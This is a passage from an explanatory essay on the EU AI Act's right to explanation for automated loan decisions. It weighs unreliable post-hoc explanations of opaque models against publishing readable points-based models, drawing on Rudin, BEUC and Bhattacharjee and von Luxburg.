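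Article 86 doesn't specify how closely an explanation has to match the system's behaviour, and the European Commission doesn't appear to have issued guidance on this. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Applicants would find that difficult with an explanation that might be false and that they can't check.

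Public bodies can find out more than applicants can. Under the amended Act, national bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain documentation about a system through the authority that supervises the market. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is an auditor with greater access to the model or even its training data.

### Publishing a readable model instead

A lender could avoid most of these problems by using and publishing a model that people can read. Suppose the model gives points for income, missed payments and a few other facts, and the lender refuses anyone with fewer than 50. An applicant can add up her own points without seeing other applicants' records. If the total doesn't match the decision, the lender has either departed from its model or used wrong data about her. An outsider couldn't check this if the points table were secret.

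Rudin argues for readable models partly because explanations of opaque models have limited fidelity. If a simple explanation always agreed with the opaque model, it could replace that model. An explanation that can't replace it must be wrong for some inputs, and the people affected don't know whether theirs are among them. Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested, and is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts.

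The usual reply is that some tasks require an opaque model. This is a good reason to use one when the input is a photograph or a long application letter, but a much weaker reason for a loan decision based on a dozen columns, where the gain in accuracy may be as small as it was on Breiman's diabetes records. A lender that wants to use an opaque model for such a decision should have to show that it is clearly more accurate than the best readable model.

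Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect companies to strongly resist publishing models that are valuable intellectual property. A company could use cryptographic proofs to show that it applied a readable model correctly while keeping the model secret, but applicants would then lose the model's main advantage, being able to read it. Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that people will understand it either. In the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, even data scientists misread the plots of a readable model. An applicant can add up their own points more easily than interpret such plots, but the total won't show whether the points are fair.
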